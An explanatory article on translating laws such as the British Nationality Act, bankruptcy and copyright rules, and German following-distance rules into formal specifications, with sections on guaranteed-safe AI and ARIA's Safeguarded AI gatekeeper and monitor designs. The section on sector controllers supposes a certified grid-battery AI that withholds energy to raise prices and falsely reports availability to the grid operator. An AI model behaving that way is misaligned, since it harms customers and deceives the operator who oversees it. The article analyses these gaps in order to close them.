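# Formalizing traffic law, market-conduct rules and other regulations as verifiable specifications

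## What it takes to turn a legal rule into a specification

Formalizing law means translating legal rules into logic or code with one defined meaning, so that a computer can apply them or check whether someone has complied. Lawyers and logicians have worked on this since at least the 1950s, mostly with statutes that determine a person's status or liability, such as citizenship and tax law. Engineers took up the subject later. They build self-driving cars and automated trading systems, whose behavior is regulated by law, and they want the applicable rules in a form that software can test.

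A specification states precisely which behaviour of a system is acceptable, in a form that a computer can check. Control engineers routinely write specifications about positions, speeds and temperatures, for instance that a drone must stay inside a safe region. A legal rule also concerns people, permissions and exceptions, and its drafters were writing for courts and officials who could fill the gaps themselves.

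### The parts of a specification

Take a street with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Two basic yes-or-no statements, called predicates, are enough to express the rule: "the car is on this street" and "the car's speed is at most 50 km/h". A formula joins them:

for every time t: if OnStreet(t), then SpeedAtMost50(t)

The phrase "for every time" makes this a formula in temporal logic, which is used to state what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit.

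A satellite receiver and a map show whether the first predicate is true, and a wheel sensor shows whether the second is. Suppose the car logs one reading a second and the log shows 48, 50 and 53 km/h, all on the street. The formula fails at the third reading, so the drive broke the rule. If the car had turned off the street before that reading, the same three speeds would have satisfied the formula.

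Even this rule leaves decisions to whoever codes it. Sampling speed once a second will miss a short burst between readings. Wheel sensors have errors. An ambulance on a call may be exempt, in which case the formula needs a third predicate and a data source for it.

A runtime monitor is a program that runs the check on a moving car and reports or blocks breaches. Verification is harder because it must establish, before the car sets off, that no possible drive will break the formula. Logs only cover past drives, so a verifier works from a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that includes how the throttle changes the speed, how steep the hills are, and how far off the speedometer can be. If the real speedometer can read 2 km/h too low, a controller that holds the displayed speed at 50 km/h may be driving at 52. A proof that assumed a perfect speedometer would still be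 mathematically valid, but the car could break a 50 km/h limit.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) is the best-known early attempt to turn a whole statute into a specification. It translated most of a 1981 citizenship statute into Prolog, a programming language in which each line is a logical rule with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Layman Allen had already argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help lawyers draft and test documents, the TAXMAN project had coded parts of American corporate tax law in the 1970s, and Ronald Stamper's LEGOL project had designed a computer language for legislation.

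Under the statute's opening provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there. In Prolog this becomes a rule whose conclusion is that x acquires citizenship on date y, with conditions on the place of birth, the date and the parents. To decide a case, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. It determines whether each condition holds from further rules (such as the Act's definition of "settled"), stored facts, calculations (such as comparing dates), or answers from the user or an expert on another statute.

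Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months of 1983, without expert legal help. Much of the work was revision. The first version concluded only that someone "is a British citizen", but the Act's third subsection depends on which earlier subsection made the person a citizen, so every conclusion had to include a date and a section number. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error, because no rigorous method exists for deriving the axioms.

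The team's most instructive problem was negation. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it, so under a naive encoding, an infant whose parents are unknown would have no qualifying parent and would not be a citizen, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The team avoided this by having the user supply the negative facts, and only once both parents had been identified. The work also exposed a gap in the Act, which has no provision for withdrawing the child's citizenship if the parents are found later and neither qualifies, though logically it would have to be withdrawn.

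They did not try to define some phrases, such as "good character". They assumed that such conditions held and let the program give qualified answers, of the form "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Where the Home Secretary could extend a deadline in special circumstances, they wrote a second rule with the decision to extend it as an extra condition. Both methods keep the logic sound by leaving the difficult judgment to a person.

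COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment from a research project on computational law, points out that only courts and tribunals can authoritatively settle the meaning of the Act's vague terms, so a user who interprets them may get a result that no court would uphold. The program also contains no case law, because there was none to include in 1983, which was partly why Sergot and colleagues picked the Act.

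### Two distinctions

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit or the condition "born in the United Kingdom", fixes its content in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care or the condition "of good character", leaves its content to later judgment. The difference is one of degree, since a court can find a hard case under almost any rule, but it matters a great deal for coding. Formalizing a rule mostly means copying decisions that lawmakers have already made, while formalizing a standard means deciding in advance what the law leaves to a judge. This kind of vagueness sets one of the firmest limits on formalizing regulations.

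The other distinction is between computing a legal result and constraining future behaviour. The Nationality Act program takes facts about the past and returns a status. The Act's first section works like a definition, so nobody can violate it. A driver can break a speed limit, however, and needs to know about the breach before it happens. Sergot and colleagues worked almost entirely on computing results, and the parts of the Act they left out included its offences.

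A program that computes a legal result, such as whether someone is a citizen, can run once the facts are known, but a controller that must obey a prohibition has to choose an action before its consequences occur. Only the controller needs a world model, because it has to predict those consequences. In practice the two tasks overlap, because a definition, such as what counts as a built-up area, often determines which prohibition applies.

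Work since the 1980s has three main strands: traffic law, tax and benefit law, and financial regulation. Traffic law mostly constrains behaviour, and researchers formalizing it rely on temporal logic. For tax and benefit law, which mostly defines how to compute amounts, they rely on default logic, in which a base rule applies unless a stated exception overrides it. Financial regulation does both. For example, a reporting duty requires a correctly computed record, while a ban on manipulation restricts what a trader may do next.

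### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), is the fullest statement of the idea that an AI system should be held to a formal specification. They argue that testing can find faults but can never show that none remain, and that safety-critical AI should instead come with a quantitative guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants are expected to. Their scheme has three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification given the model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

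The proof holds only given the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how model error weakens the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and a controller that acts once a second, this lower bound falls to about 37% after some 17 minutes. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof alone does not establish that.

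The guarantee is just as relative to the specification. A proof that a car never exceeds 50 km/h is no evidence about red lights.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car's specification may contain rules about lawful and appropriate driving, alongside rules against physical harm. They suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, plus a smaller core specification for a backup system that takes over outside the conditions the designers modelled. Their example specification for an AI system that allocates computing power in a data centre also includes legal compliance. They do not work out how to turn the statute into a formula in either case.

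"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the ways of obtaining a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The traffic-law examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Level | Kind of specification | What it might look like for traffic law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The car learns from recorded drives only |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Examiners ride along and score it |
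| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A language model reads the traffic code and rules on each manoeuvre |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | The speed-limit formula above |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks tying some human concepts to the physical world | The same formula, with a network that recognizes pedestrians |
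| 5 | Formulas composed of parts that AI writes and humans audit in full | AI drafts the traffic code in logic and lawyers check every piece |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties, at great effort | Engineers and lawyers write out the whole code themselves |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | No counterpart; it goes far beyond traffic law |

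A single coded rule is at level 3, and a body of law with its exceptions and cross-references is closer to level 5 or 6. Real systems will often combine levels, because they usually need a neural network to determine whether a predicate such as "a pedestrian is waiting to cross" is true.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many important predicates, such as "harm", have edge cases on which people disagree. Engineers can substitute a measurable proxy, but a proxy that tracks the real thing in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a powerful system optimizes for the proxy. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The same problem is familiar in law even without AI, when people follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*,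 build on the same three components and still call it an open question whether and how the programme can be realized. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.

### Sector controllers and what their specifications leave out

A sector controller is an AI system that runs equipment, such as power plants or grid batteries, in one regulated industry. It looks like a good candidate for a guarantee because engineers understand the physics and the industry already has written limits. A specification for a grid battery might require the battery to keep local voltage within a set band and cell temperature below a maximum, and to respond to a dip in grid frequency within a given time.

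Those formulas don't include price. The controller could learn to hold back energy on evenings when supply is tight, while keeping voltage, temperature and response time within bounds. Scarcity would raise the price, so its remaining sales would earn more. The verifier would correctly certify the controller, but the certificate wouldn't show whether its conduct was lawful. The certificate also wouldn't rule out a false report to the grid operator about how much energy is available if the specification had no predicate for what the controller reports.

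The omission is also unlikely to be noticed. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every effect relevant to the specification, but they allow it to leave out the rest. If the specification doesn't cover prices, the modellers have no reason to include a market, and a verifier cannot find a harm in a model that has no variable for it. Adding market law therefore also means extending the world model to include bids, prices and the behaviour of other traders. Because people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model allow a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier check the specification against each one.

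The largest public effort to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within verified limits, and listed balancing electricity grids as a possible demonstration. One sample specification caps the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing, but this does not cover overcharging a customer. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

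General-purpose AI models have since improved faster than the programme's leaders expected, and Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a dedicated team to train specialized models no longer seemed worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but allowed the existing ones to finish.

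The May 2026 revision of the thesis for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, by its new director, Ammann, puts cybersecurity first, with energy and transport to follow as the tools mature. The programme's web page now lists eight funded cybersecurity projects, and a £20 million call for more is open. For physical systems, Ammann still envisages a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, certified together against specifications of safety, robustness and performance. Market conduct is not on that list. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to hold another call for applications before then.

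## Choosing rules and settling what they mean

Before coding legal rules for a controller, a team has to list the rules that apply, work out how much of their meaning lawmakers have already fixed, and settle the rest. Mistakes at this stage are serious because the software repeats them in every case. Robodebt, an automated system for reclaiming Australian welfare payments, contained legal errors that led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports that a class action over these debts ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

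### Sorting the rules

Sorting phrases works better than sorting whole provisions, since one provision can mix several kinds of rule. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) used section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code for an experiment in *Code-ifying the Law*. The section lists debts that survive a bankruptcy. The list includes debts for fraud, which depends on what the debtor intended, and "domestic support obligations" such as child support, which are a defined legal category. It also includes student loans, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that courts have had to interpret.

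The questions in the table sort a phrase into one of six classes. Their order matters because a phrase that contains a number or has a statutory definition may still depend on someone's intent or on an official's decision.

| Question, in order | Class if the answer is yes | Example | What it needs before coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an official choose the outcome? | Official's choice | The Home Secretary may extend a citizenship deadline in special circumstances | A predicate for the decision, and a way to learn what the official decided |
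| Does it depend on what someone knew or intended? | Intent | A debt for fraud | A finding by a court, or agreed outward signs that stand in for intent |
| Does it compare a quantity with a number? | Numeric limit | A speed limit; copyright that lasts 70 years after the author's death | A data source, units, a sampling interval, an error margin and a way to count breaches |
| Does legislation define it? | Defined category | "Parliament" in Australia's Copyright Act, which includes state and territory legislatures | The definition from the right statute, and any definitions it relies on |
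| Have courts laid down a test for it? | Term narrowed by courts | "Undue hardship" | The judgments, the territory each one binds, and a choice between competing tests |
| None of these | Open standard | "Reasonable steps" to prevent copyright infringement | Measurable conditions, or a flag that passes the question to a person |

An official's decision is easy to represent with a single predicate, as in the British Nationality Act program. That predicate is of little use to a controller that must act before the official decides.

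Intent is harder to formalize because sensors can't measure it. Speeding is usually a strict liability offence, so a driver who exceeds the limit is liable whatever the reason. Many other offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, suggests these will probably be harder to encode in advance.

Even when the law defines a category, it is easy to pick the wrong definition. The US Code has several dozen definitions of "child", which can mean a family relationship in one law and an age threshold in another. One programmer in the bankruptcy experiment searched online for "dependents" and found tax-law pages, but didn't realize that bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

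Courts that narrow a term may adopt different tests for it. For "undue hardship", most US federal appeals circuits follow the Brunner standard, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this will probably remain true for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. A faithful program therefore needs as an input where the case will be heard, although the statute does not mention location.

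Open-ended legal standards often list examples. When an Australian court decides whether someone authorized another person's copyright infringement, it must consider matters that "include" the person's power to prevent it, the relationship between the two people, and any reasonable steps taken. A formula that checked only those three would wrongly treat the list as complete. Witt and colleagues suggest flagging predicates for such standards for human interpretation and giving them cautious names, such as "potential copyright infringement".

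Witt and colleagues conclude that prescriptive, self-contained rules suit coding best. Starting there is sensible, but a team that codes only the easy rules may leave out harms it set out to cover, such as price manipulation. A safer approach is to first list all the laws that apply to the equipment, then record which ones the specification omits and why.

### Concretization

Concretization replaces a general legal phrase with measurable conditions. Engineers formalizing German traffic law, for example, had to turn the duty to keep a sufficient distance into a formula. Most of the work is legal research, after which somebody has to choose the conditions and record that choice.

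Witt and colleagues set out a procedure that follows the way Australian courts read statutes:

1. Read the provision and pick out its conditions.
2. Read it again in the context of the whole Act, including the definitions, and of outside material such as explanatory memoranda and judgments.
3. Consider what Parliament was trying to achieve.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, apply the canons of construction, which are presumptions about how to read legislation (for instance, that it does not apply retrospectively).
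5. Return to the text, settle on a reading and start coding.
6. Test the code on examples, ideally from decided cases.

Step 4 is unnecessary for a simple provision. Witt and colleagues also recommend starting the tests as early as possible, alongside the coding, because testing reveals borderline cases.

Court judgments can affect even the choice of predicates. The Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" with a work, a limited use without the owner's permission, for the purpose of "research or study". One of the coders in Witt and colleagues' experiment turned this phrase into a single predicate, but in a 1990 case an Australian court had considered research and study separately. A single predicate would still give the right result if the user answered it correctly, but it would not show the user that the court had treated the two as separate questions.

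A team usually cannot ask a court to confirm its reading in advance. Under Australia's constitution, courts can hear a matter only if there is an immediate right, duty or liability to determine, so they do not advise on how a statute would apply to a planned system. Even when there is plenty of case law, a court may reinterpret the provision in a dispute with slightly different facts. A concretization is therefore a prediction, made at a particular time, of what a court would decide, and the team will need to revisit it.

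That makes recording the choice nearly as important as making it. Witt and colleagues' coders marked any predicate that needed human judgment with an asterisk and added a note, for example to consult the case law on "reporting news". They regarded this as a stopgap. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation, reports that French government agencies go further. The agencies' lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language that is meant to make each interpretation explicit, and programmers then code from it, often without looking at the statute. This produces a record, but programmers who haven't read the statute are unlikely to notice where the specification departs from it. To address this, Catala puts each piece of code next to the legal text it implements.

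A useful record for the "minimal" standard of living in the Brunner test might list the judgments consulted and at least two possible readings, such as an income below the federal poverty line, or a budget that covers necessities and a little recreation. It would also give the reading chosen, who chose it, when and why. The record should note whether that reading is stricter or more lenient than the law. The poverty line, for example, is easy to compute but stricter than the law, because courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. The record should also include what would reopen the question, such as a new appeal judgment.

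Whether it is worse to read a rule too strictly or too loosely depends on the system. In a benefits program, an overly strict reading denies people money they are entitled to. In a controller that must obey a prohibition, it usually only reduces performance, so a cautious team may choose it on purpose. But it can also break another rule. For example, a battery controller that leaves too wide a margin around one forbidden act could breach a duty to supply power.

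### Experiments on whether people code the same law the same way

Even a rule that looks as simple as a speed limit can be programmed in very different ways. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received speed readings from a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route. Working separately, they had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

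Suppose a car in a 50 km/h zone logs speeds of 52, 53, 49 and 51 km/h. A program that treats each reading above the limit as an offence issues three tickets. One that treats consecutive readings above the limit as a single offence issues two, and one that tolerates an excess of 5 km/h issues none. No one had needed to choose between these interpretations before, because a police officer with a speed gun doesn't produce a continuous stream of readings.

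Only part of this disagreement would affect a controller. The first two programs agree that the driver broke the limit and differ only on the number of penalties, which doesn't matter to a controller that must never speed. Tolerance does matter, because it changes the rule. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be lenient. Red-light cameras, for instance, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But an officer's leniency doesn't give drivers permission to speed, so a controller's specification should normally use the posted limit and leave a margin below it. The margin is necessary because the test car exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set at the limit.

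The students worked in three groups. One had to implement the letter of the law, and another also received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. Shay and colleagues recommended such specifications and rigorous testing to limit the variation. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that they also warned against leaving the coding to contractors, because someone with real rule-making authority should decide seemingly minor details. All but one of the students said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the remaining student would agree if she could write in an exemption for herself.

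Unlike the students, the coders in a study by Witt and colleagues had legal training, which might be expected to reduce the spread. Three research assistants, who had already worked together on coding legislation, spent up to seven and a half hours in each of two weeks translating parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a logic with obligations, permissions and exceptions. In the first week they separately coded four fair-dealing exceptions. In the second week they first met for two hours to agree on key predicates, then separately coded three other sections. To measure similarity, the researchers divided the number of predicates or rules that two coders shared by the average number the two had written. They calculated it again after tidying up differences in naming, verb tense and format.

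| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Predicates, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures overstate the legal disagreement. The comparison was textual, so the single rule "if A or B, then C" did not match the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although they mean the same. Much of the remaining mismatch came from differences in the level of detail. In the first week, one coder wrote 47 predicates and another wrote 106. The effect of the meeting is also hard to measure with only three people and different sections each week, and some increase in agreement was inevitable once the coders shared a list of names. Still, it is worth spending two hours to get predicates that fit together.

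Some of the differences did concern the law. The Act lists matters that "shall" be considered when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, and the third wrote them as plain statements. A program using the plain statements could not detect that a decision-maker had broken a duty by ignoring one of the matters. Agreeing on vocabulary would not have prevented this, since the coders could use the same predicates and still disagree about their legal force.

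Escher and colleagues measured correctness rather than similarity, and their results are the most worrying. Their 15 teams consisted of five computer scientists working alone, four pairs of computer scientists, and six pairs of one computer scientist and one law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn the bankruptcy excerpt into a web tool that would tell users whether it applied to their debts. The part about debt types has an undisputed structure, because courts assess each debt separately. Only two of the 15 tools got this part right, one from a pair of computer scientists and one from a mixed pair.

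Computer scientists tended to treat the statute's wording as self-explanatory. They spent a median of 7 minutes on legal research, compared with 31 for the law students. Several teams concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan, and kept that reading even when it struck them as odd. The law students understood the statute better, but much of what they understood never reached the code. They typically gave their partners an outline or flowchart, which often left out what should happen to a user with several kinds of debt, and the programmers treated it as final. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

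For "undue hardship", by contrast, six of the nine teams without a law student asked users whether the phrase applied to them, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left it out and treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests but made them stricter so they would be easier to code, often by replacing the "minimal" standard of living with the poverty line. The sixth told users to consult a lawyer.

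The programmers were nonetheless confident. Fifteen of the 19 would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, while none of the law students would. Escher and colleagues caution against generalizing to well-funded commercial projects, because the participants were students working on a short task. But the results undermine the assumption that a clear law is safe to code, or that adding a lawyer to the team is enough.

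The one mixed team that succeeded worked differently from the others. Its law student asked how the program's files fitted together and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code, and both members kept going back to the statute. Escher and colleagues found the other teams' mistakes by running imaginary debtors with several kinds of debt through each tool, which any team could have done itself. A reasonable routine is to agree on predicates first, have two people code the hard provisions independently, and let the lawyer write test cases that combine conditions.

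### Translating existing law or drafting law and code together

All three experiments started from law that was already in force. The alternative is to write the legal text and the code at the same time, so that lawmakers settle what the text means. This approach is part of the "rules as code" movement. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes that governments create an official version of their rules that computers can use. The term "rules as code" is loosely defined. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) calls it a broad heuristic, and one of the definitions that COHUBICOL collects describes it as a method of project management.

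In 2018, New Zealand's Better Rules programme brought policy staff, legislative drafters and programmers together for three weeks to model existing law on property-tax rebates and holiday pay. The team found it hard to extract machine-readable rules from law that wasn't written for that use, and recommended developing policy, legal text and code together. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation credits this programme and a French project with prompting widespread interest. In 2020, the Observatory listed experiments in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Jersey. The Australian state of New South Wales produced a digital version of its Community Gaming Regulation.

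Joint drafting is attractive mainly because drafters can still fix the problems that coding exposes. The team that coded the British Nationality Act found a gap in its treatment of abandoned children only after Parliament had passed the Act. Joint drafting also lets programmers ask drafters what they meant, and it might spare companies from each paying for their own interpretation of the same rule.

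One objection is that drafters might start writing rules to suit the computer. Witt and colleagues expect pressure towards strict categories and precise rules, and point out that legislators often choose vague terms deliberately so that a law can cover new technology or unforeseen facts. The mixed teams in the bankruptcy experiment gave way to this kind of pressure when they replaced a flexible test with the poverty line. In Barnes, de Koker and colleagues' (2020) collection of comments on the OECD paper, Louis de Koker called for an impact assessment to help governments decide where to apply the approach.

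Another objection is that giving code legal authority could degrade the rule of law, as the New Zealand report *Legislation as Code* (2021) warned. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, explain this worry by comparing code with Canada's two legal traditions, common law and civil law, whose terms each come with a history and a body of legal principles. Code has neither, so they accept it as another language for expressing law but not as a system of norms in its own right. The objection is weaker when a government publishes code as guidance, but guidance leaves users with some of the uncertainty that an official version is supposed to remove.

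Joint drafting also depends on the kind of collaboration that failed in most of Escher and colleagues' mixed teams. A government has more time and better lawyers than those teams had, but it would still need people who can check each other's work. Merigoux and colleagues propose that lawyers and programmers work in pairs from the start, with the programmer writing the code and the lawyer reviewing it against the statute. Witt and colleagues also found pair work useful, but neither group compared the error rates of pairs and individuals.

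The operator of a power plant or grid battery will rarely have a choice, because the market rules it must obey are already in force and any translation has to respect the existing guidance and judgments on them. A regulator writing a new rule does have a choice, and could code a draft to find the gaps, correct the wording, and then publish the code and its test cases as a non-binding aid, leaving the legal text as the only authority.

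## Formalizing road traffic law

Much of the work on formalizing traffic rules uses German law. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) expressed rules for driving on German motorways as logical formulas in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They point out that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases on limited evidence. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so it can apply much more precise rules.

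Germany's rule on following distance leaves much for an engineer to specify. Under § 4(1) of the road traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), drivers must keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The duty applies "in der Regel" (as a rule), and the provision gives no numerical distance. It also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason.

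### Linear and metric temporal logic

To check a drive against a formula, software first turns the recording into a trace, which lists the predicates that are true at each time step. Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒), and adds operators that refer to other time steps. The table also includes three operators that refer to earlier time steps, which researchers often add for traffic rules.

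| Operator | Name | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| X p | next | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| O p | once | p holds now or held at some earlier step |
| P p | previously | p held at the step before this one |
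| p S q | since | q held at some point, and p has held ever since |

LTL can express the order of events but cannot directly state how long they last. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to an operator, so G[0,3] covers only the next three seconds and O[0,3] only the last three.

Suppose a car logs one step per second, and the predicate "safe gap" is true, false, false and then true. The formula G(safe) fails, while F(safe) holds. The rule "whenever the gap is too short, the car restores it within two seconds" becomes

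G(¬safe ⇒ F[0,2] safe)

The drive satisfies this formula because the gap recovers two seconds after the first bad reading. If the rule allowed only one second, the same drive would break it.

A third language, signal temporal logic (STL), can also give the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule. If the rule requires a gap of 20 m and the car leaves 25 m, the margin is 5 m. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider this margin useful for duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance.

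### Translating the following-distance rule

Maierhofer and colleagues extract the rule from its legal sources, make it concrete in plain language, define predicates, and combine these into a formula.

**Extracting the rule.** The distance rule comes from § 4(1) and from Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries base their own codes on. For other rules, the team also used court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers.

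**Concretizing it in plain language.** The two sentences of § 4(1) become two rules. Under the distance rule, a car must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or more of them stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a fixed time to restore a safe distance. The rules are written in plain language so that lawyers can review them without knowing formal logic.

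The wording of § 4(1) doesn't mention vehicles that cut in. The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions, and the exception for cut-ins is the only one in the formula. A court could recognize others.

**Defining the predicates.** Engineers call the car under test the "ego" vehicle. Another vehicle is in front of the ego if its rear bumper is further along the road than the ego's front bumper. The two are in the same lane if both touch that lane, so a car straddling a line is in two lanes. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the ego's, and is heading towards the ego's side. These definitions require a map that divides the road into short lane segments, called lanelets.

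**Writing the formula.** In slightly simplified notation, the result is

G( SameLane(ego, other) ∧ InFront(other, ego) ∧ ¬O[0,3]( CutIn(other) ∧ P ¬CutIn(other) ) ⇒ SafeDistance(ego, other) )

The expression "CutIn ∧ P ¬CutIn" is true only at the step where a cut-in begins, when the vehicle is cutting in but wasn't one step earlier. With "¬O[0,3]" in front, the condition holds only if no cut-in has begun in the last three seconds. The whole formula therefore requires a safe distance to any vehicle ahead in the same lane, except during the three seconds after that vehicle starts to cut in. The monitor repeats the check for every vehicle within sensor range.

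The formula is short because its predicates hold most of the content, and mistakes are easy to make in them. For the ban on needless braking, Maierhofer and colleagues treat braking as abrupt if it exceeds 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead, or if the car keeps a safe distance but brakes more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle in front. The predicate refers only to vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a person who has stumbled onto an empty motorway would violate the formula, although the driver clearly has a compelling reason.

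The printed definition of this predicate also contains a slip. It has the form "if the car is decelerating, then …", and in logic such a statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a car holding a steady speed counts as braking unnecessarily. About 95% of recorded drivers passed the test, so the software evidently used "and" instead of "if … then". Testing the printed definition on a car at constant speed would have exposed the slip.

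### Working out the safe distance

The predicate SafeDistance still needs a number of metres. Let v be the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The front car brakes at rate b and travels another u²/(2b) before it stops. The car behind continues at its old speed for a reaction time t, which takes it v·t further, and then brakes at rate a over a distance of v²/(2a). To stop behind the front car, it needs a starting gap larger than

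v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

The table applies this to two cars that are both travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h.

| Reaction time | Braking of the car behind | Braking of the car in front | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² (the values of Maierhofer and colleagues) | 11.1 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 20.25 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
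| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 41.25 m |

The required gap is very sensitive to braking. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 8 to 6 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap at a reaction time of 0.3 seconds rises from 9 m to 27.75 m.

Choosing these parameters means deciding what the law requires. § 4(1) doesn't settle whether a driver must allow for a car in front with better brakes, or whether a car that reacts faster than a human may follow more closely. Someone who enters a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² for both cars, for example, has decided that the law lets drivers assume equal brakes.

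German drivers learn a simpler rule of thumb: leave half the speedometer reading in metres. At 108 km/h that is 54 m, far more than any gap in the table. The StVO makes this rule binding only in § 2(3a), for certain vehicles that may drive on ice or snow without winter tyres, and it limits those vehicles to 50 km/h. For lorries over 3.5 tonnes and for buses, § 4(3) sets a fixed minimum gap of 50 m on motorways at speeds above 50 km/h.

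The rule of thumb is also used to set fines. A separate regulation sets the penalties for breaking the code, according to *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), a guide from a state ministry (Hessisches Ministerium für Wirtschaft) and a motoring club (ADAC Hessen-Thüringen). Above 80 km/h, according to *Bußgeldkatalog für Pkw-Fahrer*, a guide for car drivers, graduated fines begin when the gap falls below five tenths of half the speedometer reading, which is 27 m at 108 km/h. At that speed, a car that leaves 20.25 m could satisfy the formula and still fall into the €100 band, and one that leaves just over 11.1 m would fall into the €160 band.

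The fine bands depend only on speed and gap. A manufacturer could argue that § 4(1) only requires a car to be able to stop, which a car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can do from a shorter distance. That may be a good argument, but a cautious specification would still require the larger of the formula's distance and the distance below which fines begin.

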